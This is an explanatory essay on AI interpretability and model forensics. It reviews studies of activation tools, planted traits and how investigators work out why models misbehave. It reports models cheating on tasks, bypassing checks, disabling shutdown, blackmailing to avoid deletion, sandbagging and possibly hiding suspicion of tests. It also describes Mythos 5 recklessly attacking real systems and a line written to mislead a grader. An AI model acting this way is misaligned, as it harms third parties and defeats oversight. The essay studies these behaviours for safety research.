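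| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions of any of the three predictors, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Opus did no better with the tools on Qwen either. Allowing more consultations or showing more of the activations didn't help. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

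The tools did affect the predictors' answers. After consulting the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims about Gemma and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Two cases from earlier runs show how a tool can help or mislead. In the first, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's explanations suggested that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor lowered its probability that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

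In the other case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter. Given only the transcript, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere except in that default setting.

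### Why the outputs leave out causes

The NLA's explanations almost always described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge checked the explanations for 479 true claims and found explicit statements that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6%). When the judge read the explanations for every token, not only those the predictor had chosen, the figure was 1.2%.

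Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by just 0.001, apparently because the transcript already contained most of the same information.

One possible reason is that identifying an activation is different from explaining what it does, as Šekrst and Geld point out. The reconstructor may need the fact that the text is about a function with inputs named max and min, but not the fact that other names would have prevented the error. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this. As they trained NLAs, the explanations at first got better at naming the technique behind a model's answer to a maths problem, then got worse while the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that explanations may lose information useful to an auditor as they gain information that helps more with reconstruction.

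In that case, different training could produce better tools. But Karvonen and colleagues also consider the possibility that activations contain too little information about causes, and that researchers would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. An activation records part of what the model computed on one prompt. Predicting what it would have computed on a different prompt may also require knowing how the later layers would respond.

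### Traces of narrow training

The tools did better in auditing games partly because a planted trait often shows up where it doesn't belong. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but never mentioned in the conversation. The randomNum case offered no such clue because the misleading names were in the prompt.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how obvious these traces can be. They studied 33 model organisms, including models that believed false facts and one that had learned to love cats. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated texts, both before and after the training that gave it the trait, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

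trace = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They then strengthened the trace by steering the model along it. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". An agent given this kind of evidence and allowed five prompts per model identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent allowed 50 prompts but not given the evidence did so for 39%.

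The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can do better on them by always keeping that subject slightly active. When the researchers removed the trace, the models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, though some models then learned the false facts less well.

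How researchers train a model organism can affect how well interpretability tools work on it, even when the trait is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. The interpretability tools' success still varied widely across training methods.

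The traits were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers built them into one of the developer's own training stages instead of adding separate training at the end. They were also harder to find in another 96 models that learned a trait by imitating other models' answers. Activation oracles identified the trait 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. Imitation may remove the unnatural style of the original training data while preserving the trait.

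Mixing in unrelated data obscured the trait less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the trait harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and had little effect in the other four. The ranking of training methods also varied across traits and base models. All the models had about a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

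Szablewski and colleagues warn that their best results generally depended on comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the trait. That comparison is often unavailable for models that people use. An investigator who doesn't know how a model acquired a motive therefore can't assume that a tool will succeed as often on that model as it did in an auditing game.

### Could the tools still suggest what to look for?

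If the purpose of an NLA is to suggest hypotheses, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, a test that supplies the hypothesis does not measure how useful the tool is for that purpose.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by re-examining four of the published NLA case studies. Three were the planned rhyme, the reply in Russian and the sum for which the model ignored a faulty calculator. In the fourth, a model kept stating a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, to suggest five explanations.

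Each model tried each case ten times. In most cases, the published cause was among the first three suggestions all ten times. The lowest figure was six out of ten, for Opus 4.5 on the Russian reply. Both models predate the paper on NLAs, but Lindsey and colleagues published the finding about planned rhymes in 2025, so Opus 4.5's training data may have included it.

The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included helpful details. Even so, the result weakens the case for the NLA as a source of ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. An investigator can easily get a short list of plausible causes from the behaviour alone. She then has to find out which is right, and the tools didn't help with that in the CHIVE experiments. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts or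 for finding a trait planted in a model organism.

### What the test excludes

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. Their negative result is therefore not evidence against interventions. They also don't know how accurate the best possible predictions from activations would be, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

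*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what interventions can add. The researchers asked models to judge descriptions of personal disputes, and in half the cases the user suggested that the description's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model, based on DeepSeek-R1, from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the model acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses.

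To find out how the suggestion worked, the researchers kept a response fixed and compared the probability of each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They trained a small added network to reproduce the difference, and it pointed to the wording of the question and to tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching activations at those positions in the original model removed a substantial part of the suggestion's influence and sometimes changed the final answer. Someone reading the response would probably not have looked for the influence in its punctuation. But the researchers already knew what the influence was, because they had put it in the prompt.

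The choice of behaviours may also have favoured the baseline. CHIVE keeps a behaviour only if an edit to the prompt can clearly switch it on or off. An intelligent reader can usually find the cause of such behaviours in the transcript without any tools. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B are also far smaller than the leading models, and those models' internals might contain more that their transcripts don't reveal.

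Karvonen and colleagues admit that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit when they can simply make the edit and see what happens. They think their result matters mainly as a warning about cases where that check isn't available, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. The tools might do better there, since an unspoken suspicion, like a secret word, doesn't appear in the transcript. But finding the suspicion would not show that the model would have acted differently without it.

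## Can a hidden motive be established after an alarming action?

Knowing why a model acted matters much more when a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it than when a model gets a function's range wrong. The agent may have wanted to escape oversight, or it may have been trying to speed up a slow program. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, points out that these two motives need different remedies. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should stop a confused agent, but an agent that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

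The essay calls a harmful action *misalignment* if the model knew it was going against what the user wanted, and a *mistake* if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. An investigator therefore has to find out what the model knew as well as what it was trying to do.

### Reading first, then changing the situation

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) call this kind of investigation *model forensics*. They first read many records of the model at work, including its written reasoning, to collect possible motives. Then they change the prompt or the environment in a way that should affect the model's behavior under one motive but not the others, and rerun the model many times. Because nobody knows the true motive, they look for agreement between methods unlikely to go wrong in the same way. They did not examine the models' internals. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper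 on the same method, applies it to six environments.

In one environment, the open model Kimi K2.5 had to make an email to investors as persuasive as possible. The company's documents included a legal review showing that the main client was a government agency in Myanmar using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the review with a harmless one.

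When the model had to attach a note explaining its changes, it gave several reasons for its warnings: protecting investors every time, legal compliance 97% of the time and ethics 84% of the time. But the warnings depended most on the ethical content. They fell from 65% to 35% when the product monitored vehicles instead of people, about three times the effect of any other single change. The notes listed the model's considerations without showing how much each one affected its warnings. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which is consistent with the experiment.

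Changing the recipient made the results harder to interpret. The model added a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues infer that it wanted to protect people who were about to make a financial decision. However, the recipients differ in more than the money they have at stake. An agent that cared only about human rights might still think that a letter to a landlord is the wrong place to raise them, or that informing the press is not its job. The researchers say the main difficulty with the method is that it is often unclear what a change to the prompt has changed for the model.

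One motive can also mask the effect of another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings only from 65% to 59%, a difference that could be chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same move reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. Ablation has the same problem when a network contains redundant routes.

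### Judging one's own cheating

In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from 1 to 1,024 in at most 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program reported whether the number was higher or lower, but 30% of these reports were false. The program's source code showed which file held the number, and the model opened that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers made the reports reliable, so that the number could always be found within 15 guesses, the model still opened the file in 8.1% of runs. Most of the cheating therefore depended on how hard the honest method was.

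Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether opening the file had been a legitimate solution. It answered yes about 80% of the time when they asked about its own run, but never when they presented the behaviour in the third person. They see this as a degree of rationalisation.

The contrast shows that the model could recognise the act as cheating, but it is weaker evidence about what the model judged at the time. The question about its own run came after a long record of its reasoning, and language models tend to continue in line with their earlier text. Asking the model just before it opened the file would have been a better test of whether it cheated knowingly.

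The model also cheated more when it spent the first few paragraphs of a run thinking about the rules and the grading than when it went straight to the search problem. When the researchers restarted it from two different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65.3% of runs with one and 37.7% with the other. A motive found in one run may therefore reveal little about what the same model would do after a different start.

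A third environment tested more directly whether a model knew it was defying the user. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes, but errors already in the library blocked the save. There were many of them, and the model often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check, against its instructions. It took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the task in the third person, though it should sometimes have done so if it honestly thought that was best.

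The researchers then let the model choose how broadly someone would review its work. A model that was hiding a shortcut should prefer a narrow review that would miss it, but this one chose the narrow option no more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing everything. It may have had nothing to hide, but it may also have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats the model's laziness as established but leaves open whether it was aware of doing anything wrong.

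### An apparent refusal to be shut down

Some models working through maths problems disabled the mechanism that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who also worked on the forensics project, investigated further, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises their findings.

The models had instructions to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but they could not do both, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models to prioritize the shutdown instruction, the resistance disappeared.

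This is a good experiment because it removed only the conflict between the instructions. The models still faced shutdown, so a strong drive to keep running should have produced the same resistance as before. The best explanation is that the models had been trying to finish the task.

A weak preference for staying on would also fit the evidence, if it were strong enough to decide between conflicting instructions but not to override a clear one. To check for this, a researcher could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model acting only to finish its work would then have no reason to interfere. She could also keep the original conflict but tell the model that another machine would complete any remaining problems.

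The essay lists nine other cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1, facing deletion, blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%, which leaves the remaining cases unexplained. The essay collects these examples to argue for careful investigation, so we can't infer from them what share of alarming actions are harmless.

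### The dispute over sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. In a sandbagging experiment that Singh, Kroiz and colleagues adapted from earlier research, a model had to take an arithmetic test and found a documentation file. According to the file, if the model scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. When a low score had the bad consequences instead, R1 fell below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs, so the questions were not too hard for it.

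R1's written reasoning suggested confusion. In one run, it returned repeatedly to the question of whether R1 was supposed to avoid being too good at arithmetic, and ended with the conclusion that the test required a low score. The researchers therefore tried to make the user's wishes clearer without ordering the models to do their best. In one version, they removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed" and marked the passage about consequences as a comment for developers. In another, they moved the passage to a log of changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not meant to see it. Together the changes reduced underperformance to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. The researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all the underperformance in both models.

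A researcher who had worked on an earlier OpenAI and Apollo Research study of o3 objected in the comments. That study varied the consequences of a high score, and the model underperformed when it stood to lose its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score had other consequences. The researcher asked why the kind of consequence would matter if the model had merely misread what the user wanted.

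The forensics team replied that the prompt begins by saying the user wants to see whether the model can be deployed. Only a threat to deployment conflicts with that opening, they argued, so only that threat would cause confusion. The critic then produced results from prompts without the opening. In many of them, o3 still underperformed significantly when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but not when it faced the other consequences. The team accepted that this answered their objection. They had already withdrawn their strong wording about o3, whose full reasoning they could not read, but they remained confident about R1.

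The critic also objected that, with enough changes to a prompt, one can probably stop almost any misbehaviour and then claim that the model was confused. The team answered that it had designed its changes for R1, aimed them only at the suspected confusion, and applied them unaltered to o3, rather than searching for changes that worked on o3. This makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't rule out that the model prefers to be deployed and acts on this preference only when it has an excuse.

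Together, the experiments suggest that both the clarity of the prompt and the type of consequence affected o3, although the two groups used somewhat different documents. A mention of deployment may make the file look more like an instruction, or o3 may have wanted to avoid the consequence and taken advantage of the ambiguity.

Two further experiments could help distinguish confusion from a wish to avoid the consequence. A researcher could show the documents to fresh copies of o3 that are not taking the test and ask what score the user wants. If the copies find the versions with different consequences equally clear, but o3 underperforms only when its own deployment is at stake, confusion is a poor explanation. The researcher could also keep all the wording about deployment but make the consequence apply to a different model. o3 should then stop underperforming if it was trying to protect its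 own deployment, but not if it had misread the document.

### Did the model silently suspect a test?

All these experiments took place in artificial environments, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs.

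Singh, Kroiz and colleagues distinguish *simulation awareness*, in which a model notices that its surroundings are artificial, from *evaluation awareness*, in which it also works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers often conflate the two. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the funding email might be a test, but it added warnings about equally often whether or not it said this. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had only simulation awareness. Another commenter pointed out, however, that the model might have suspected a test in every run and mentioned it only in some.

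Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder (NLA). In one safety test, the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

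To measure this systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and used the NLA to explain the activation at each. A second model judged whether each explanation expressed awareness of a test, and a response counted as aware if any explanation did. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough estimate of the noise. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

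Counting a response as aware because of a single explanation makes the measure very sensitive. If each explanation has a probability p of mentioning a test, and the 50 explanations are independent, the probability that a response counts as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and about 39% when p is 1%. Explanations of the same response are not really independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show that a small change in the NLA's choice of words could look like a large change in what the model suspects. The estimate of the noise is also rough. If the true rate among coding sessions were 10%, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer about one time in nine.

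The researchers then tried to raise and lower the measure using a steering vector, which they built from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the vector raised the measure and steering away from it lowered the measure. In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

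These results would be expected if the model suspected a test, but also if it only represented the prompt as artificial or recognised the format of an exam. A more realistic prompt looks less like an exam, and real coding sessions don't look like one at all. Some explanations counted as showing test awareness only named the benchmark the question came from. Steering doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, because adding a direction associated with tests may make the NLA write about tests whether or not the model believes it is in one.

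Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply. They designed the judge to ignore explanations that only described a task's format or subject, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. They also prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards, because the question might make the model suspicious and a deceptive model could lie. But they acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true belief. They recommend the measure only for comparisons, and don't take a rate of 20% to mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the passage where it did so.

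The best way to separate the two readings would be to test cases where they imply different results. A researcher could use clumsy, exam-like prompts that the model has good reason to think come from a real customer, and natural-looking prompts that it has good reason to think belong to a test. If the measure followed the style of the prompt, it would be detecting artificiality. The researcher would then need to steer the state and check whether the model's behavior changed.

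### A first verdict withdrawn

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge real incidents in which four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a real company's database.

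In July the company reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had regularly described the internet as simulated in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this account and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from their own statements alone. By then its researchers had examined the Mythos 5 incident in several ways:

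| Method | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | It treated 72% of the results of its actions as simulated and 1% as real. |
| Showing each result separately to fresh copies of the model | They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. |
| Pausing the run to ask about real-world effects | It admitted that there might be some in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told the answer was private. |
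| Adding evidence of a real internet at one key step | The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. |
| Adding a line stating outright that the host was real | It stopped trying to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. |
| Reading its activations with an NLA | At 44 of the 234 actions where it called the setting simulated, the explanations described it as real. |

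Fresh copies of the model could recognise the evidence, so a lack of ability does not explain the mistake. The model continued as its doubts grew and stopped once it was certain. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue and was reckless about the possible harm. The company found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to conceal anything. On this account, the model was pursuing the aim it had been given, but it is unclear how sincerely it believed its own excuse.

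The replays also suggest that the model carried on partly because it had already started. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. A wish to deceive would not obviously explain this pattern.

Changing the input in the same kind of experiment gave a clearer answer about why another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted. The model had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Adding a record that confirmed the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the replays where it still did so, it only read data. The model had evidently relied on the assumption that it was authorised,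 though it hardly ever examined that assumption.

The model's internals contributed little by comparison. The 44 mismatches would mean more if we knew how often an NLA describes a genuine simulation as real. In one example, the NLA referred to a "real" payment page, which might only mean that the page had loaded properly. NLA explanations also suggested rationalisation in 4% of the model's answers to the researchers' questions. The researchers point out that this could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and "building a justification" is a fair description of that text. A second tool found words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" slightly more active when the model called the setting simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a control).

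Written reasoning helped researchers find hypotheses, but it also misled people and software. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half.

### How cautious are the published verdicts?

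Anthropic says its findings from Mythos 5's internals are inconclusive by themselves and "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what the model said and its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd, since relying on written reasoning produced the wrong first verdict in this incident and the replays did more to correct it. Anthropic also has reasons to be cautious about replays, which never perfectly reproduce the original environment. A model may also continue misbehaving in a replay because the earlier part of the record already contains misbehaviour.

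According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models also offer ordinary explanations for alarming behaviour. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the model may have refused to help with some safety research because it took the requests for attempts to trick it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview attributes overly aggressive actions to the model being too eager to complete the user's task. The essay counts this as a benign explanation, but Anthropic's September assessment cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier, milder form of the misalignment it found in Mythos 5. Investigators who agree on a motive may still disagree about whether it excuses the model.

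A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research left a similar uncertainty. Safety training made covert actions rarer, but it also made the models mention tests more often. According to The Decoder, it is therefore unclear whether the models learned to follow the rules or to behave well when they suspected a test.

Others who report the findings can easily lose such caution. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations suggest that the model was thinking about a grader and saw the line as a way to mislead it. The Decoder calls the line a deliberate attempt to deceive. The false statement is suspicious even without the NLA, but a copied programming habit could also have produced it. One could test this by telling the model that a person will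 read every line and no automatic checker will run. If the model added the line to fool a checker, it should usually leave the line out under these conditions.

### Testing the investigators

None of these investigations established a secret goal. The models may have had none, or the methods may be better at finding ordinary explanations than at confirming sinister ones. To find out, researchers need to test the methods on models that behave alike, when they already know which ones have a secret goal.

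*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough attempt to construct such a pair. In both records, a model has to repay a friend by email address, and the money goes to an address that is one letter off. The first model has secret instructions to pay the wrong person. The second had none and was trying to repay the friend, but the researchers edited its record afterwards so that the wrong address appears throughout. An investigator who doesn't know which is which should be able to incriminate the first model and clear the second. The essay suggests making the same comparison with models trained to be covertly misaligned. That would be closer to the case that worries developers, because such a model might have no written instructions for an investigator to find.

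## Should explanations from internals be treated as revisable interpretations?

Anthropic withdrew its first account of the Mythos 5 incident about two months after publishing it, which was reasonable because it had new evidence. Some people go further and conclude from such cases that an explanation of a model's behaviour is only ever one reading among many. Others think a network contains a correct explanation of what it does, and that researchers have to keep looking until they find it. Barez and colleagues list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

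### An explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view. They note that trained networks can handle new inputs. A network trained on random data can only memorise it. To generalise, a network has to pick up regularities, which allow a short description. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network that generalises contains such regularities in its structure, and that its steps from input to output already explain the output, although nobody has written the explanation down. They call the ideal version of this explanation the network's *ur-explanation*.

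This gives faithfulness a definite target. On their definition, an explanation E is faithful to a model M, over some set of inputs, to the extent that at every layer i

state predicted by E at layer i ≈ activation computed by M at layer i

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still fail this test. For example, "the model memorised a link between Dallas and Austin" and "the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin" predict the same answer but different intermediate states.

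The definition isn't enough to identify a usable explanation, because a complete copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and how much it can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, quoting a maxim that a neural network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. They note that a safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering. They also accept that a researcher's theory shapes what she finds. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has assumed before seeing any results that features are rarely active and correspond to directions.

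They also hold that a network has only one ur-explanation. This is harder to defend now that researchers have found thousands of circuits and algorithms that pass the same tests on one tiny network. A realist can answer that those tests were too lenient. In the three-input network that decides whether to delete a file, requiring an explanation to match every neuron favours "it adds three numbers" over both the tidy algorithm and the furtive one. Nobody has been able to apply such a strict standard to a large language model.

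Even a perfect ur-explanation would not directly state a motive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish causal explanations from those that cite a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", and they define mechanistic interpretability as a search for the causal kind. To establish a motive, a researcher would still have to show that some of the causal steps represented an outcome and selected the means to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the network is only part of an AI agent, which also includes the software that picks tokens and runs tools. A complete account of the network would explain why the delete command had, say, a 30% probability, but it would not fully explain how the file was deleted.

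### More than one good description

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a system into parts. Biologists treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event when they study a brain circuit, and as the opening and closing of ion channels when they study the cell. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other. Similarly, if one sparse autoencoder represents "legal language" as one feature and another splits it into two, neither need have failed. The difference is a problem only for someone who assumes there is a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene, given what they are trying to do.

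A pluralist can't choose whichever explanation they prefer, because they have as much reason as a realist to drop one that predicts badly. The biologist's two descriptions are compatible, as are "the agent deleted the file because a comment called it superseded" and "these neurons raised the probability of the delete command". But "it was tidying up" and "it was hiding a fault" imply different behaviour when the programmer already knows about the fault, so unless the agent had both motives, one of them will predict badly.

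### Is there a short explanation to find?

Hendrycks and Hiscott put the sceptical case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following every molecule. Similarly, a driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another, because countless small factors played a part. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth as much. If so little text could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. Short explanations also tend to omit unusual cases, where the risks often are.

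They support this with earlier findings in the field. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but researchers found in 2020 that setting some of the network's layers to random values hardly changed the maps. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that showed a clear pattern in one set of sentences and a different pattern in another. Google DeepMind later spent months locating the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled a single task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

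The argument from size works against a one-paragraph summary of a whole model, but it is much weaker against an explanation of one action. A forecaster can explain yesterday's storm in a paragraph, even though nobody can summarise the atmosphere in one. Similarly, the driver may simply have wanted the shade of a tree. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an action alarming enough to investigate tends to be unusual, and an explanation that fits the model's ordinary behaviour may not cover it.

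Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons. Williams and colleagues respond to the charge of reductionism by arguing that a mechanistic explanation can cite large patterns as well as small parts. Under either approach, a researcher who names a broad pattern "honesty" has to test that name, just as she would for a single neuron.

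The sceptics and the realists disagree less than they seem to. The AI Frontiers essay calls it an assumption that AI reasoning consists of processes people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false. They differ over how likely it is to be true. Even if the sceptics are right, there is still a fact about what made the agent delete the file, though it may be too complicated for anyone to state.

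### Mistaken, selective, or about nothing

An explanation of a model can be mistaken, and it depends on a purpose and a vocabulary that somebody has chosen. Even together, these points don't imply that there is no fact for the explanation to get right, though people often draw that much stronger conclusion from one or both of them.

An explanation can be mistaken only if there is something for it to be mistaken about, so the fallibility of explanations, if anything, counts against the stronger claim. "Mistaken" can't just mean that later researchers will prefer a different account, because an explanation can fail its first test before anyone has thought of an alternative. For example, when researchers swapped "Texas" for "California", the model could have kept answering "Austin", regardless of what they hoped to see.

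There are still facts to discover, whatever vocabulary a researcher chooses. Suppose she asks whether a state that tracks "outdated" files contributed to the deletion. She may be asking only because she wants to know whether she can trust the agent to clean up a project, and someone with other interests might have called the files "superseded". But once she has specified which activations to replace and what to replace them with, her interests don't affect whether the agent deletes the file when she reruns the session.

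In some cases, there may still be no fact about which explanation is correct. To show this, someone has to argue, as Quine did for translation, that two explanations would remain equally good given all possible evidence. The tidy and furtive descriptions of the three-input network are equally good in this sense. But for a real agent, the two motives would eventually lead to different behaviour, so the claim that there is no fact about a particular agent's motive needs evidence like any other.

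A realist can accept all the revision this requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanations as falsifiable and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so an explanation may be roughly right and still need correcting. But revision would be arbitrary without a rule about when to revise. Suppose a researcher removes a state she calls "hiding the fault" and the agent goes on hiding faults. She may say that the motive is also stored somewhere else, and she may be right, since networks contain redundant routes. But then she has to say where and test that too. If she would give this answer after every failed test, her explanation no longer rules anything out.

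### How researchers changed their minds about neurons

The field recently revised part of its basic vocabulary. For years, most researchers believed that single neurons were useless as units of explanation because each one mixed unrelated concepts. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the usual account, in which researchers looked for neurons that matched single concepts and quickly learned that there weren't any. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur at the same time. This was a main reason researchers built sparse autoencoders.

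Doubts about this picture grew during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that a model's MLP neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence. He now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

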